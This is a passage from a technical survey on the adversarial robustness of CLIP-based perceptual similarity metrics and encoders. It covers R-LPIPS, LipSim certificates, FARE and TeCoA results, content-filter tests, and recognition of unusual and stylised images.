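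In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, the ensemble fine-tuned on NIGHTS. An l2 perturbation of 0.5 reduced its agreement with people from 96.2% to 46.3%. Spread evenly over the image, that perturbation would change each pixel value by a third of a step on the 256-level scale. At a radius of 2, agreement fell to 0.9%. They also attacked the embedding directly, without any candidate images. At a radius of 1, the average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its perturbed copy was about 0.6, which is also the distance between some pairs of photographs with quite different content.

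These weaknesses can matter even without an attacker. Developers sometimes train image-restoration programs to score well on a metric, and training can exploit the same errors that an attacker would. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) cites cases in which this made the restored images worse or added visible artefacts.

### R-LPIPS: adversarial training on human judgements

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied adversarial training to the version of LPIPS built on AlexNet, an image classifier. For a reference x and two distorted versions $x_0$ and $x_1$ from BAPPS, they solve

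$$\min_{w,\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\left(g_\theta(D_0,D_1),h\right).$$

Here $D_0$ is the LPIPS distance from the reference to the attacked image $x_0 + δ$, and $D_1$ is the distance from the reference to $x_1$. Both depend on the channel weights w. A small network, $g_\theta$, turns the two distances into a predicted choice, and the loss ℓ compares this prediction with the human judgement h. Training changes w but not AlexNet, so R-LPIPS can rely less on fragile channels but can't make the channels themselves more robust. FARE and TeCoA, by contrast, adjust the whole encoder.

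In the original evaluation, an attack on one candidate at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 lowered the average BAPPS score from 69.8% to 59.9% for LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS. R-LPIPS's advantage under attack is small, and the attack was probably weak, because an undefended network normally loses nearly all its accuracy at this radius. When Croce and colleagues attacked the reference image at half the radius, R-LPIPS scored only 7.0%. The two tests perturb different images and may count split votes differently, but the second result makes it hard to see R-LPIPS as robust.

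Ghazanfari and colleagues also compared photographs with perturbed copies. At a radius of 0.05, about 13/255, LPIPS gave nearly all these pairs a distance above 0.5, a level at which earlier work had found differences visible to people. R-LPIPS gave them much smaller distances. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, since a metric that gave small distances to every pair of images would do the same. Ruling that out would require comparing these distances with R-LPIPS's distances between images that people see as different.

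### LipSim: a guarantee from a Lipschitz bound

LipSim restricts the encoder itself so that a guarantee follows from its construction. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

Let x be the reference, a the candidate that the metric picks and b the other one. If all embeddings have length 1, cosine similarity is a dot product, and a leads b by

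$$M(x)=f(x)\cdot f(a)-f(x)\cdot f(b)=f(x)\cdot\left(f(a)-f(b)\right).$$

Perturbing the reference changes this lead to

$$M(x+\delta)=M(x)+\left(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\right)\cdot\left(f(a)-f(b)\right).$$

A dot product can't be more negative than minus the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the Lipschitz bound limits the length of the first vector to $\|\delta\|_2$. It follows that

$$M(x+\delta)\ge M(x)-\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2.$$

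The lead therefore stays positive, and the choice stays the same, for every perturbation shorter than the certified radius

$$R=\frac{M(x)}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2}.$$

In the example above, the lead is 0.04. If the two candidates' embeddings have a similarity of 0.82, they are 0.6 apart, and the certified radius is 0.04/0.6, or about 0.067. A more general bound from earlier work ignores the distance between the candidates and certifies a radius of only 0.02. Calculating the larger radius requires only the three embeddings, so it adds almost no computation.

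The formula also caps R at 1, because the reference's embedding has length 1 and so M(x) can't exceed the distance between the candidates' embeddings. LipSim therefore can't have a certificate at the l2 radius of 3 that Croce and colleagues used for their attacks, however it is trained. The guarantee also covers only changes to the reference. Covering attacks that alter the candidates too would require a different bound.

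Ghazanfari and colleagues built such an encoder by chaining 27 layers that are each 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole chain 1-Lipschitz. Scaling its output to length 1 could break this guarantee, because a vector of length 0.1 would stretch tenfold. They first add a constant vector to make the embeddings longer than 1, because shortening such embeddings to length 1 never moves them further apart. LipSim returns no result if an embedding is still shorter than 1, but this didn't happen on NIGHTS.

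LipSim's encoder first learned to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. It then trained on NIGHTS with a loss that applies whenever the similarity score of the image people chose does not exceed the other image's score by a set margin. DreamSim used a margin of 0.05, while LipSim used up to 0.5 because a larger gap between the scores gives a larger certified radius. The table gives the percentage of human choices that LipSim matched on clean images and with a certificate at three l2 radii.

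| Dataset | Training margin | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| NIGHTS | 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |
| BAPPS | 0.5 | 74.3 | 31.2 | 15.1 | 6.8 |

These radii are very small. The largest, an l2 length of 0.42, changes each pixel value by less than a third of one intensity level if spread evenly. At that radius, fewer than a quarter of the NIGHTS answers are both correct and certified.

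### Certified and measured robustness

A certificate gives a lower bound on a metric's robustness because it covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from future attacks. Testing the metric against known attacks gives an upper bound, since it can't be more robust than its result under the strongest attack tried.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can differ widely. For LipSim with the 0.2 margin, 11.2% of answers on NIGHTS were correct and certified at a radius of 0.42, but 82.9% remained correct under attack at a radius of 0.5. The true robust accuracy at these radii could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. DreamSim has no certificates, which means only that this method can't prove it robust, but the attacks show that it fails.

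Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack. *LipSim* reports that, at an l-infinity radius of 0.03 (about 8/255), the LipSim metric kept 75.3% accuracy on NIGHTS under ordinary PGD but only 15.2% under APGD.

A metric can have a theorem about its error without being certified. BiRQA, a newer metric that rates a distorted image's quality against the original, trains on perturbed images and unperturbed "anchors" whose quality scores are reliable. Its loss penalises a perturbed image's score if it rises above that of the next better anchor or falls below that of the next worse one. Gushchin and colleagues prove that the largest scoring error in a batch is at most the sum of the anchors' own error, the gap in quality between neighbouring anchors, and the largest violation of this ranking. Their example, on a ten-point scale, gives a bound of 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45 points.

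The ranking violation in this bound is calculated from the perturbations in the batch, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks that weren't used in training. The evidence for BiRQA's robustness comes from experiments. Under attacks it had not trained on, its rank correlation with human quality ratings was 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.30 to 0.57 before the defence. Gushchin and colleagues also describe certified defences as too slow for real-time use, which is true of methods that average over many noisy copies of an image but not of LipSim's certificate.

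### Robust accuracy of the three defences

Croce and colleagues attacked all three kinds of defence with 100 steps of APGD. They used an l-infinity radius of 4/255, as in the training of their robust CLIP and DINO encoders, and an l2 radius of 3, which was not used in that training. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The LipSim results are for the version with a margin of 0.5, which was the most robust LipSim version on NIGHTS.

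| Metric | NIGHTS, l-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, l2 3 | BAPPS, l-infinity 4/255 | BAPPS, l2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 16.2 | 26.9 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| LipSim | 32.8 | 53.1 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
| DINO ViT-B/16, FARE | 72.2 | 73.2 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 74.3 | 66.1 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | 81.9 | 78.5 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
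| CLIP ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 79.1 | 79.7 | 29.2 | 27.0 |

The robust encoders are clearly ahead on NIGHTS. TeCoA's ConvNeXt-B leads LipSim by 49 points under the l-infinity attack and 25 points under the l2 attack, although LipSim was designed for l2 perturbations and trained on NIGHTS. The l2 lead, measured at a radius of 3, is especially useful evidence because the robust encoders were trained only against l-infinity attacks. The two threats overlap, though, since an l2 perturbation of 3 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about two intensity levels.

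The results on BAPPS are much lower and less consistent. Under the l2 attack, the FARE-trained ConvNeXt-B scored 6.0%, below the older metrics LipSim and R-LPIPS, and TeCoA's ConvNeXt-B was less than a point ahead of LipSim. These scores contradict Croce and colleagues' statement that all the robust CLIP and DINO encoders beat LipSim and R-LPIPS by large margins in both clean and robust accuracy. Every metric in the table also falls below the 50% that guessing would give under this attack.

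One likely reason is that the two candidates in BAPPS are usually versions of the same patch. Both are close to the reference, so one is only slightly closer than the other, and an attack can easily reverse their order. For TeCoA's ConvNeXt-B, l-infinity robust accuracy was 45.2% for patches distorted by small neural networks but only 11.3% for intermediate video frames. The test also enlarges each 64-pixel patch to 224 pixels before the attack, which gives the attacker twelve times as many values to change. BAPPS may also set nearly contradictory requirements, since a good metric has to be sensitive to faint noise in a candidate but insensitive to equally faint noise that an attacker adds to the reference.

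Fine-tuning with LoRA on unperturbed NIGHTS images made robust encoders more robust. Under attack at 4/255, accuracy on NIGHTS rose from 74.3% to 85.6% for the FARE-trained ConvNeXt-B and from 81.9% to 87.2% for the TeCoA-trained one. Croce and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reduces the weight of the remaining fragile features. The gain may also have a simpler cause, since the DreamSim training loss widens the preferred candidate's lead and an attacker then has more to overcome. A wider lead does not help when the encoder is fragile, and the ordinary ConvNeXt-B stayed at 0% after fine-tuning.

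### Checks on the attacks

Adversarial training does not certify robustness, so the high scores for robust encoders are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. An attack can miss perturbations that would succeed because it stops too early, its optimisation is faulty, or the model's gradients do not lead it to them (gradient masking). Croce and colleagues tested for all three problems on NIGHTS.

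The first check was a longer attack on the FARE-trained ConvNeXt-B. Its l-infinity robust accuracy was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 steps. Under the l2 attack, accuracy fell only from 66.1% at 100 steps to 65.6% at 1,000. Stopping at 100 steps therefore explains almost none of the measured robustness.

Increasing the radius tests whether the attack's optimisation works. With a large enough radius, an attacker could replace the reference with an entirely different picture, so a working attack should succeed every time. Accuracy did reach zero for TeCoA's ConvNeXt-B at large radii, so the attack can work on this kind of model. TeCoA's encoder also stayed ahead of LipSim across the radii tested, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of 4/255 or 3 as the radius.

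To check for gradient masking, they used Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the model's output. After 5,000 attempts per image, it had not succeeded on any triplet where APGD had failed. If the gradients had been badly misleading, a search that doesn't use them should have succeeded on at least a few. Square Attack is weaker than APGD when gradients are reliable, so this result can't rule out further adversarial perturbations.

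These checks make a gross error unlikely. But they cover one or two encoders on one dataset, and all test only bounded changes to the reference image. A metric could pass them and still fail when someone rotates, crops or partly covers that image, or alters the candidates.

### Content filters and image search

A perceptual metric can also work as a content filter. Croce and colleagues gave each new image the label of the most similar image in a collection of 1,500, divided equally into safe, borderline and sexually explicit images. Their attacker knew the encoder but not the filter's collection, and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images labeled correctly.

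| Metric | Safe images, clean | Unsafe images, clean | Unsafe images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, ordinary | 89.4 | 91.6 | 4.2 |
| DreamSim | 88.6 | 95.6 | 5.4 |
| R-LPIPS | 40.2 | 62.6 | 35.2 |
| LipSim | 69.2 | 65.8 | 26.2 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 88.6 | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, FARE, tuned on NIGHTS | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.8 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | 74.2 | 79.0 | 70.4 |

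The FARE-trained encoder is the most practical choice here. It loses almost no performance on clean images and still detects three quarters of unsafe images under an attack that defeats ordinary CLIP and DreamSim. R-LPIPS and LipSim are poor filters even without an attack.

The ranking under attack depends on how the filter handles borderline images. The FARE version labelled 18.6% of attacked unsafe images as safe, compared with 8.2% for the TeCoA version, which put most of the other images it got wrong in the borderline group. If a person reviews every borderline image, TeCoA lets fewer unsafe images through but gives the reviewer more to check.

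Without any attack, the TeCoA encoder labelled 9.8% of unsafe images as safe, slightly more than it did under attack. The test therefore can't have used the strongest possible attack, and an attacker who knew the filter's collection would probably lower all these detection rates.

LAION, the organisation behind large collections of captioned web images, detects unsafe images with a small classifier, trained on 240,000 examples, on top of an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14. This detector helped remove 176 million images, about 3%, from the LAION-5B dataset. Someone who wanted unsafe images in a future dataset would have a reason to attack it. Croce and colleagues compared the detector with their similarity filter, now without the borderline group, and with a combination that rejects an image if either one flags it.

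| Detector | Safe accepted, clean | Unsafe caught, clean | Safe accepted, attacked | Unsafe caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| FARE-trained CLIP | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION detector and FARE-trained CLIP | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

The attacker again knew only the encoder. An attacker who also knew LAION's classifier reduced that detector's accuracy to 0% for both kinds of image. The 91.0% for the combination comes from attacking its two parts separately, each with its own perturbation. A real attacker would have to fool both with one perturbation, so 91.0% is a conservative estimate, but an attacker with full knowledge of LAION's classifier could still lower it.

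Under attack, the combination accepts only 9.3% of safe images, because an attacker can get an image rejected by triggering a false alarm in either part. This matters if the attacker wants harmless material removed from a dataset. The more common problem is false alarms on clean images. Out of 100 million safe images, the combination would discard about 10.4 million, compared with 1.8 million for the LAION detector alone.

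A similar test filtered photographs of guns out of ImageNet. Under attacks of size 8/255, detection fell from 99.1% to 9.9% with ordinary CLIP, but only from 98.0% to 92.4% with the FARE version. This probably overstates FARE's advantage, because the test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which FARE had used to make the encoder robust.

The landmark searches from the previous section showed the same contrast. On the medium-difficulty Paris images, an attack at 4/255 that required no knowledge of the stored photographs lowered ordinary CLIP's retrieval score from 74.6 to 2.4. The FARE version fell from 64.1 to 58.6 and TeCoA's from 58.8 to 57.4, so FARE's lead over TeCoA shrank from 5.3 points on clean images to 1.2 under attack. LipSim with the 0.5 margin scored 21.2 before any attack.

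### Why the best encoder depends on the task

TeCoA is more robust than FARE in the 2AFC tests and usually more accurate, while FARE does better in search and filtering. Their training losses may explain the difference. TeCoA can discard details that are vulnerable to attack if it doesn't need them to distinguish ImageNet's classes, whereas FARE has to keep them, even when they are hard to make robust.

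Discarding fragile detail does little harm in a NIGHTS triplet, where all three images belong to one category and the encoder only ranks two candidates. A search compares an image with hundreds or thousands of others, so it depends on how the encoder arranges very different images. FARE preserves much more of that arrangement than TeCoA does outside ImageNet's categories. The difference is clearest with ViT-B/16, where the FARE version detected 94.8% of clean unsafe images and the TeCoA version detected 32.2%.

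Fine-tuning on NIGHTS can damage the same arrangement. The training loss never compares images from different categories, so fine-tuning can move whole categories closer together if that improves the ranking of images within each one. After LoRA fine-tuning, the FARE-trained ConvNeXt-B correctly identified 7 percentage points fewer of the clean unsafe images and 10 points fewer of the safe ones, and its score on the Oxford landmarks fell from 42.2 to 34.6. The TeCoA-trained version improved slightly on clean images in both tasks, perhaps because TeCoA training had already removed much of the structure that fine-tuning would have damaged.

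### Scoring edited images with CLIP-JEM

CLIP's image-text similarity needs protection too, because researchers use it to score text-guided image editing. They average the cosine similarity between the edited images and the texts describing the requested changes. Ganz and Elad tested whether CLIP-JEM, their encoder trained on adversarial and self-generated images, gives a more reliable score than ordinary CLIP.

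Perturbations of up to 2/255 lowered the scores of Imagic's edits and raised those of the unedited originals and pure noise.

| Images | CLIP, clean | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM, clean | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic's edits | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited pictures | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The attack reversed ordinary CLIP's ranking, so that the unedited pictures and the noise both scored well above the real edits. CLIP-JEM kept all three groups in the right order, but the gap between its average scores for edited and unedited pictures shrank from 0.021 to 0.009, and a larger perturbation might close it. The averages may also hide individual pictures whose order changed.

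Ganz and Elad also mixed increasing amounts of random noise into Imagic's edits. Ordinary CLIP gave noisier versions higher scores up to a noise share of about 45%, whereas CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. They attribute this to the part of CLIP-JEM's training that lowers the scores of unrealistic images. A comparison with CLIPAG, which lacks that part, would show how much adversarial training contributes. They didn't compare either score with people's ratings of the edits, so their results suggest that CLIP-JEM is harder to fool, but don't show that it ranks competent edits as people would.

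## Recognition of unusual and stylised natural images

The FARE and TeCoA encoders match human similarity judgments more often than ordinary CLIP does in 2AFC tests. However, they name the objects in unusual photographs far less accurately than ordinary CLIP, even when the images have not been attacked.

### Accuracy on four sets of unusual images

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. Each was included only if ResNet-50 networks misclassified it and gave the correct class a probability below 15%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) puts human accuracy on these photographs at about 90%. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects with unusual positions, camera angles and backgrounds. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

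Wang and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on all four sets without any attack. Their comparison includes OpenCLIP, an ordinary CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images from LAION. The table shows accuracy as percentages.

| Encoder | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, L/14 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| OpenCLIP, L/14 | 46.5 | 59.9 | 84.9 | 59.6 |
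| FARE-2, L/14 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| TeCoA-2, L/14 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 80.1 | 58.4 |
| FARE-4, L/14 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 80.2 | 56.7 |
| TeCoA-4, L/14 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 74.4 | 54.2 |
| Delta-CLIP, H/14 at 336 pixels | 46.1 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 68.3 |

The FARE and TeCoA encoders started from the OpenAI model in the first row, so their losses are the differences from that row. FARE-4 lost 47 points on ImageNet-A and 25 on ObjectNet, but fewer than 5 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. TeCoA-4 lost slightly more than FARE-4 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. On sketches, FARE-4 lost only 2.9 points and FARE-2 lost none.

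Delta-CLIP has the highest accuracy on renditions and sketches. Even under attack at 4/255, it correctly classified 81.5% of a sample of ImageNet-R and 57.4% of a sample of ImageNet-Sketch, slightly more than FARE-4 did on clean images. On ImageNet-A it is well ahead of FARE-4 but 25 points behind OpenAI's model. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's model, which trained on a private dataset, tends to do unusually well on ImageNet-A, and OpenCLIP's score is almost the same as Delta-CLIP's. But OpenCLIP is a smaller network with a lower resolution and less training data. An ordinary model that matched Delta-CLIP in these respects might score well above 46%, so Delta-CLIP may still have lost some accuracy through adversarial training.

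### An audit of 22 models

Jia and colleagues asked whether robust CLIP models also cope better with difficulties other than pixel-level attacks. They tested four ordinary CLIP models, four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, and four models each from the SigLIP 2, PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2 families. The tasks were zero-shot classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object) and answering questions about images.

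Each task used ordinary images and three kinds of difficult ones. The first was ImageNet-A. The second was images containing misleading words, such as a label reading "dog" on a cat, and included RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with physically attached labels. The third was generated pictures of animals. A search procedure evolved the prompts for these, such as one about two green dogs stretching on a foggy day, until a classifier mislabelled the resulting pictures more than 84% of the time.

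In classification, robust CLIP scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below ordinary CLIP on both. Ordinary CLIP also did badly on the generated animals, at 38.3%. SigLIP 2 was the most reliable family overall. Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP does worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, and that training against synthetic perturbations doesn't generalise well to natural difficulties.

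The result for ImageNet-A agrees with the measurements by Wang and colleagues, but both groups tested FARE and TeCoA encoders. The audit did not include Delta-CLIP, so its conclusion applies to brief fine-tuning, not to robust CLIP in general. The audit's scores also appear to be averages over groups of models, and those models may differ in size and training radius.

The classification results are easier to interpret than those for the other two tasks. For segmentation, Jia and colleagues attached an existing decoder, CLIPSeg, to intermediate layers of each CLIP encoder. If that decoder was trained on ordinary CLIP's features, it would do worse with a robust encoder whose features had changed, even if they still contained the object's outline. Jia and colleagues warn that frozen encoders with added components may not represent complete systems well.

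The failure on misleading words is unsurprising, since the images CLIPAG generated still contained caption words despite its robust training. In the audit's heatmaps, robust CLIP's attention was smoother than ordinary CLIP's but was still drawn to the text.

### Forgetting and lost detail

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting to ImageNet, whose photographs are much less varied than CLIP's original training data. FARE and TeCoA fine-tune only on ImageNet, so recognition of other images can deteriorate unchecked. Accuracy on ImageNet-A may be especially vulnerable because its makers chose photographs that ResNet-50 networks get wrong, and further training on ImageNet could teach CLIP some of the same mistakes. This can't fully explain the drop, since accuracy also fell steeply on ObjectNet, whose makers did not select photographs that way.

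The amount of ImageNet training can't explain the size of the loss either. FARE-2 and FARE-4 were trained for the same number of passes over the same photographs, yet FARE-4 scores 17 points lower on ImageNet-A. The larger radius must be responsible, and it could lower the score in two ways. It requires bigger changes to the encoder, which may damage more of what CLIP learned, and it requires the encoder to be less sensitive to faint detail in every image.

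*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) favours an explanation based on detail, in which an encoder that resists small pixel changes also becomes less expressive. FARE preserved more of CLIP's sensitivity to such changes than TeCoA did, which fits FARE's higher accuracy on all four sets at the same radius. However, fine-tuning on clean images also reduced sensitivity somewhat, so adversarial training is not the only cause.

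At first, the pattern of losses across the image sets also seems to support this explanation. The table below shows how four changes to OpenAI's L/14 model affect accuracy, in percentage points. Replacing its 336-pixel version with the 224-pixel one removes detail, which lowers accuracy most on ImageNet-A. The other rows compare the 224-pixel model with OpenCLIP and the two FARE encoders.

| Change | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
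|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | −1.1 | −6.7 | −2.8 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Different training data (OpenCLIP) | −2.7 | −24.3 | −9.0 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE at 2/255 | −1.0 | −30.2 | −15.5 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| FARE at 4/255 | −4.7 | −47.1 | −25.0 | −7.6 | −2.9 |

But switching to OpenCLIP produces the same pattern without reducing resolution or using robust training. ImageNet-A seems to magnify almost any difference between encoders, so a large loss there is weak evidence for any particular cause.

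Wang and colleagues also tested the encoders on photographs of car models, close-ups of textures and satellite images. These image sets are more useful for telling the explanations apart. The scores are again clean zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Car models | Textures | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, L/14 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| OpenCLIP, L/14 | 89.6 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
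| FARE-4, L/14 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 18.2 |
| TeCoA-4, L/14 | 37.8 | 38.0 | 22.5 |
| Delta-CLIP, H/14 at 336 pixels | 91.7 | 60.0 | 37.8 |

Telling car models apart almost always requires attention to detail, and Delta-CLIP does it better than either ordinary encoder, so a robust encoder can keep a good deal of detail. TeCoA-4 lost 40 points on cars and FARE-4 only 14, although they used the same photographs and the same radius. Most of TeCoA's loss must therefore come from its objective, which trains the encoder only to separate ImageNet's classes, and this is good evidence for forgetting.

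On satellite images, however, Delta-CLIP scores about 25 points below both ordinary models, even though it never went through ImageNet fine-tuning. Satellite images may depend on faint detail that robust training suppresses, or Delta-CLIP's training data may have included few of them. Forgetting is probably the larger cause of the damage to the fine-tuned encoders, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Comparing them with Delta-CLIP can't show how much each cause contributes, because the models also differ in size, data, captions and resolution.

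Training on more varied images helps only partly. Among the methods that train with captions or labels, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reported the best average clean accuracy with web images and their own texts. FARE, which uses no text, still did better, so the choice of loss also matters.

A direct test would be to run FARE on web images instead of ImageNet, with the same starting model, radius and number of training steps. If accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet recovered, forgetting would be the main cause; otherwise, the loss of detail would be the better explanation.

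### Shape and texture

Robust encoders might also rely more on an object's outline and less on its surface. That would help with sketches, and it could hurt on ObjectNet, where unusual angles change the outline. Researchers usually test this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among all answers that name either object:

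$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}.$$

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, applied this test to ordinary CLIP. ViT-L/14 named the shape in 50.7% of images and the texture in 33.5%, which gives a shape bias of 60%, compared with 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the shape bias of the 336-pixel CLIP model from 59.8% to 32.1%. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also found that ImageNet fine-tuning weakened CLIP's shape bias, but fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss preserved it.

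No one seems to have published shape-bias measurements for FARE, TeCoA or Delta-CLIP. In the closest evidence available, *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarial training changed ImageNet classifiers from texture-biased to shape-biased. The same may not hold for CLIP, because it starts with a much stronger shape bias than those classifiers, and fine-tuning on ImageNet can push it towards texture while the adversarial perturbations push it towards shape.

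A broader comparison with people comes from Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*. They tested robust classifiers on 17 sets of altered or stylised images for which human answers exist. Besides accuracy, they measured error consistency, which asks whether a model and a person fail on the same images more often than chance would produce:

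$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. If a person is right 90% of the time and a model 60%, $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. An observed share of 0.66 gives a consistency of 0.19, or 19%.

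The table shows results for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, XCiT-S12. The robust versions were trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. All figures are percentages, and in the cue-conflict column only shape answers count as correct.

| Classifier | Cue conflict | Sketches | Changed contrast | Average of 17 sets | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 17.4 | 61.3 | 83.6 | 54.5 | 17.9 |
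| ResNet-50, robust | 43.1 | 60.5 | 29.3 | 53.1 | 24.7 |
| XCiT-S12, ordinary | 25.6 | 71.1 | 98.9 | 68.9 | 19.5 |
| XCiT-S12, robust | 46.8 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 60.6 | 24.1 |
| People | 77.6 | 91.6 | 66.1 | – | – |

The robust classifiers gave more shape answers and made somewhat more human-like mistakes, but they recognised fewer images overall. As with FARE, accuracy on sketches hardly fell. It collapsed on images with reduced contrast, where ordinary classifiers did better than people and the robust ones did worse. Robustness can reduce recognition here because cutting a photograph's contrast to a twentieth shrinks an edge of 100 intensity levels to 5, barely more than the 4 levels that the classifier has learned to withstand.

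Adversarial training may increase human-like mistakes less in CLIP than in standard models, because ordinary CLIP already makes some. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that CLIP's errors on sketches were much more human-like than those of standard models, although a substantial gap remained across all 17 datasets. Adversarial training also doesn't bring classifiers near the human level of shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), an adversarially trained model stayed well below the human range and grouped images mainly by scene instead of by shape.

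The cue-conflict test has drawn several objections. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the test's texture cues also contain colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may not reflect texture alone. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test shows which cue a model follows when the two conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) finds it suspicious that adversarial training raises the cue-conflict score more than methods designed to teach shape. This objection assumes that adversarial training should not particularly affect reliance on shape, which is part of what the test is meant to measure.

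A model's shape bias can also rise without any improvement in how well it perceives shape. When Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues added strong random noise to the images, the shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT, a multimodal language model, rose to 89.5%. The noise destroyed texture without making outlines clearer. Robust training could raise CLIP's shape bias similarly, by making the encoder less sensitive to fine texture. Delta-CLIP's 60% on close-ups of textures suggests that a robust encoder can still use texture, so greater reliance on shape is the weakest of the three explanations for the lost accuracy.

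### Similarity and recognition as separate abilities

Robust CLIP encoders are not more human-like on every measure. People recognise about nine in ten ImageNet-A photographs, ordinary CLIP about seven and FARE-4 fewer than three. Fine-tuning therefore moved the encoder further from human performance on ImageNet-A, although it moved the same kind of encoder closer to human judgements on NIGHTS. Reznik and colleagues' work on classifiers is consistent with this, and they recommend evaluating robustness and human alignment as distinct properties.

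The two findings can both be true because recognition, like image search, involves comparing images across many categories, whereas each NIGHTS triplet stays within one. Suppressing fragile features can improve an encoder's similarity judgments within a category while removing some features it needed to tell categories apart.

It is also possible that the robust embeddings still contain the information but no longer line up with the right captions. Training a simple classifier on FARE's embeddings of some ObjectNet photographs and testing it on the rest would check this. If it did as well as one trained on ordinary CLIP's embeddings, the damage would be to the embeddings' match with text, not to the visual information they contain. Delta-CLIP is robust and still recognises renditions and sketches well, but it has no published 2AFC score, so it is unknown whether one robust encoder can beat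 ordinary CLIP at both similarity and recognition.

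## Robust encoders inside multimodal language models

Several groups have put robust encoders into multimodal language models, mainly LLaVA, and measured how well the models' captions and answers withstand attack. There is much less evidence on whether the gradients of those answers are recognisable.

### From an image to an answer

LLaVA's CLIP image encoder outputs a vector for each patch of the picture. A small network called the projection converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these "image tokens" along with the question and predicts the answer one token at a time. OpenFlamingo uses the same encoder with a different language model, whose layers use the image vectors through cross-attention instead of receiving them as extra tokens.

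LLaVA first trains the projection on captioned images, then trains the projection and the language model together on questions and instructions about images. The encoder normally stays frozen in both stages, so the language model can't alter its embeddings. Photographs reconstructed from those embeddings, and the encoder's agreement with human similarity judgements, therefore stay the same as before LLaVA's training.

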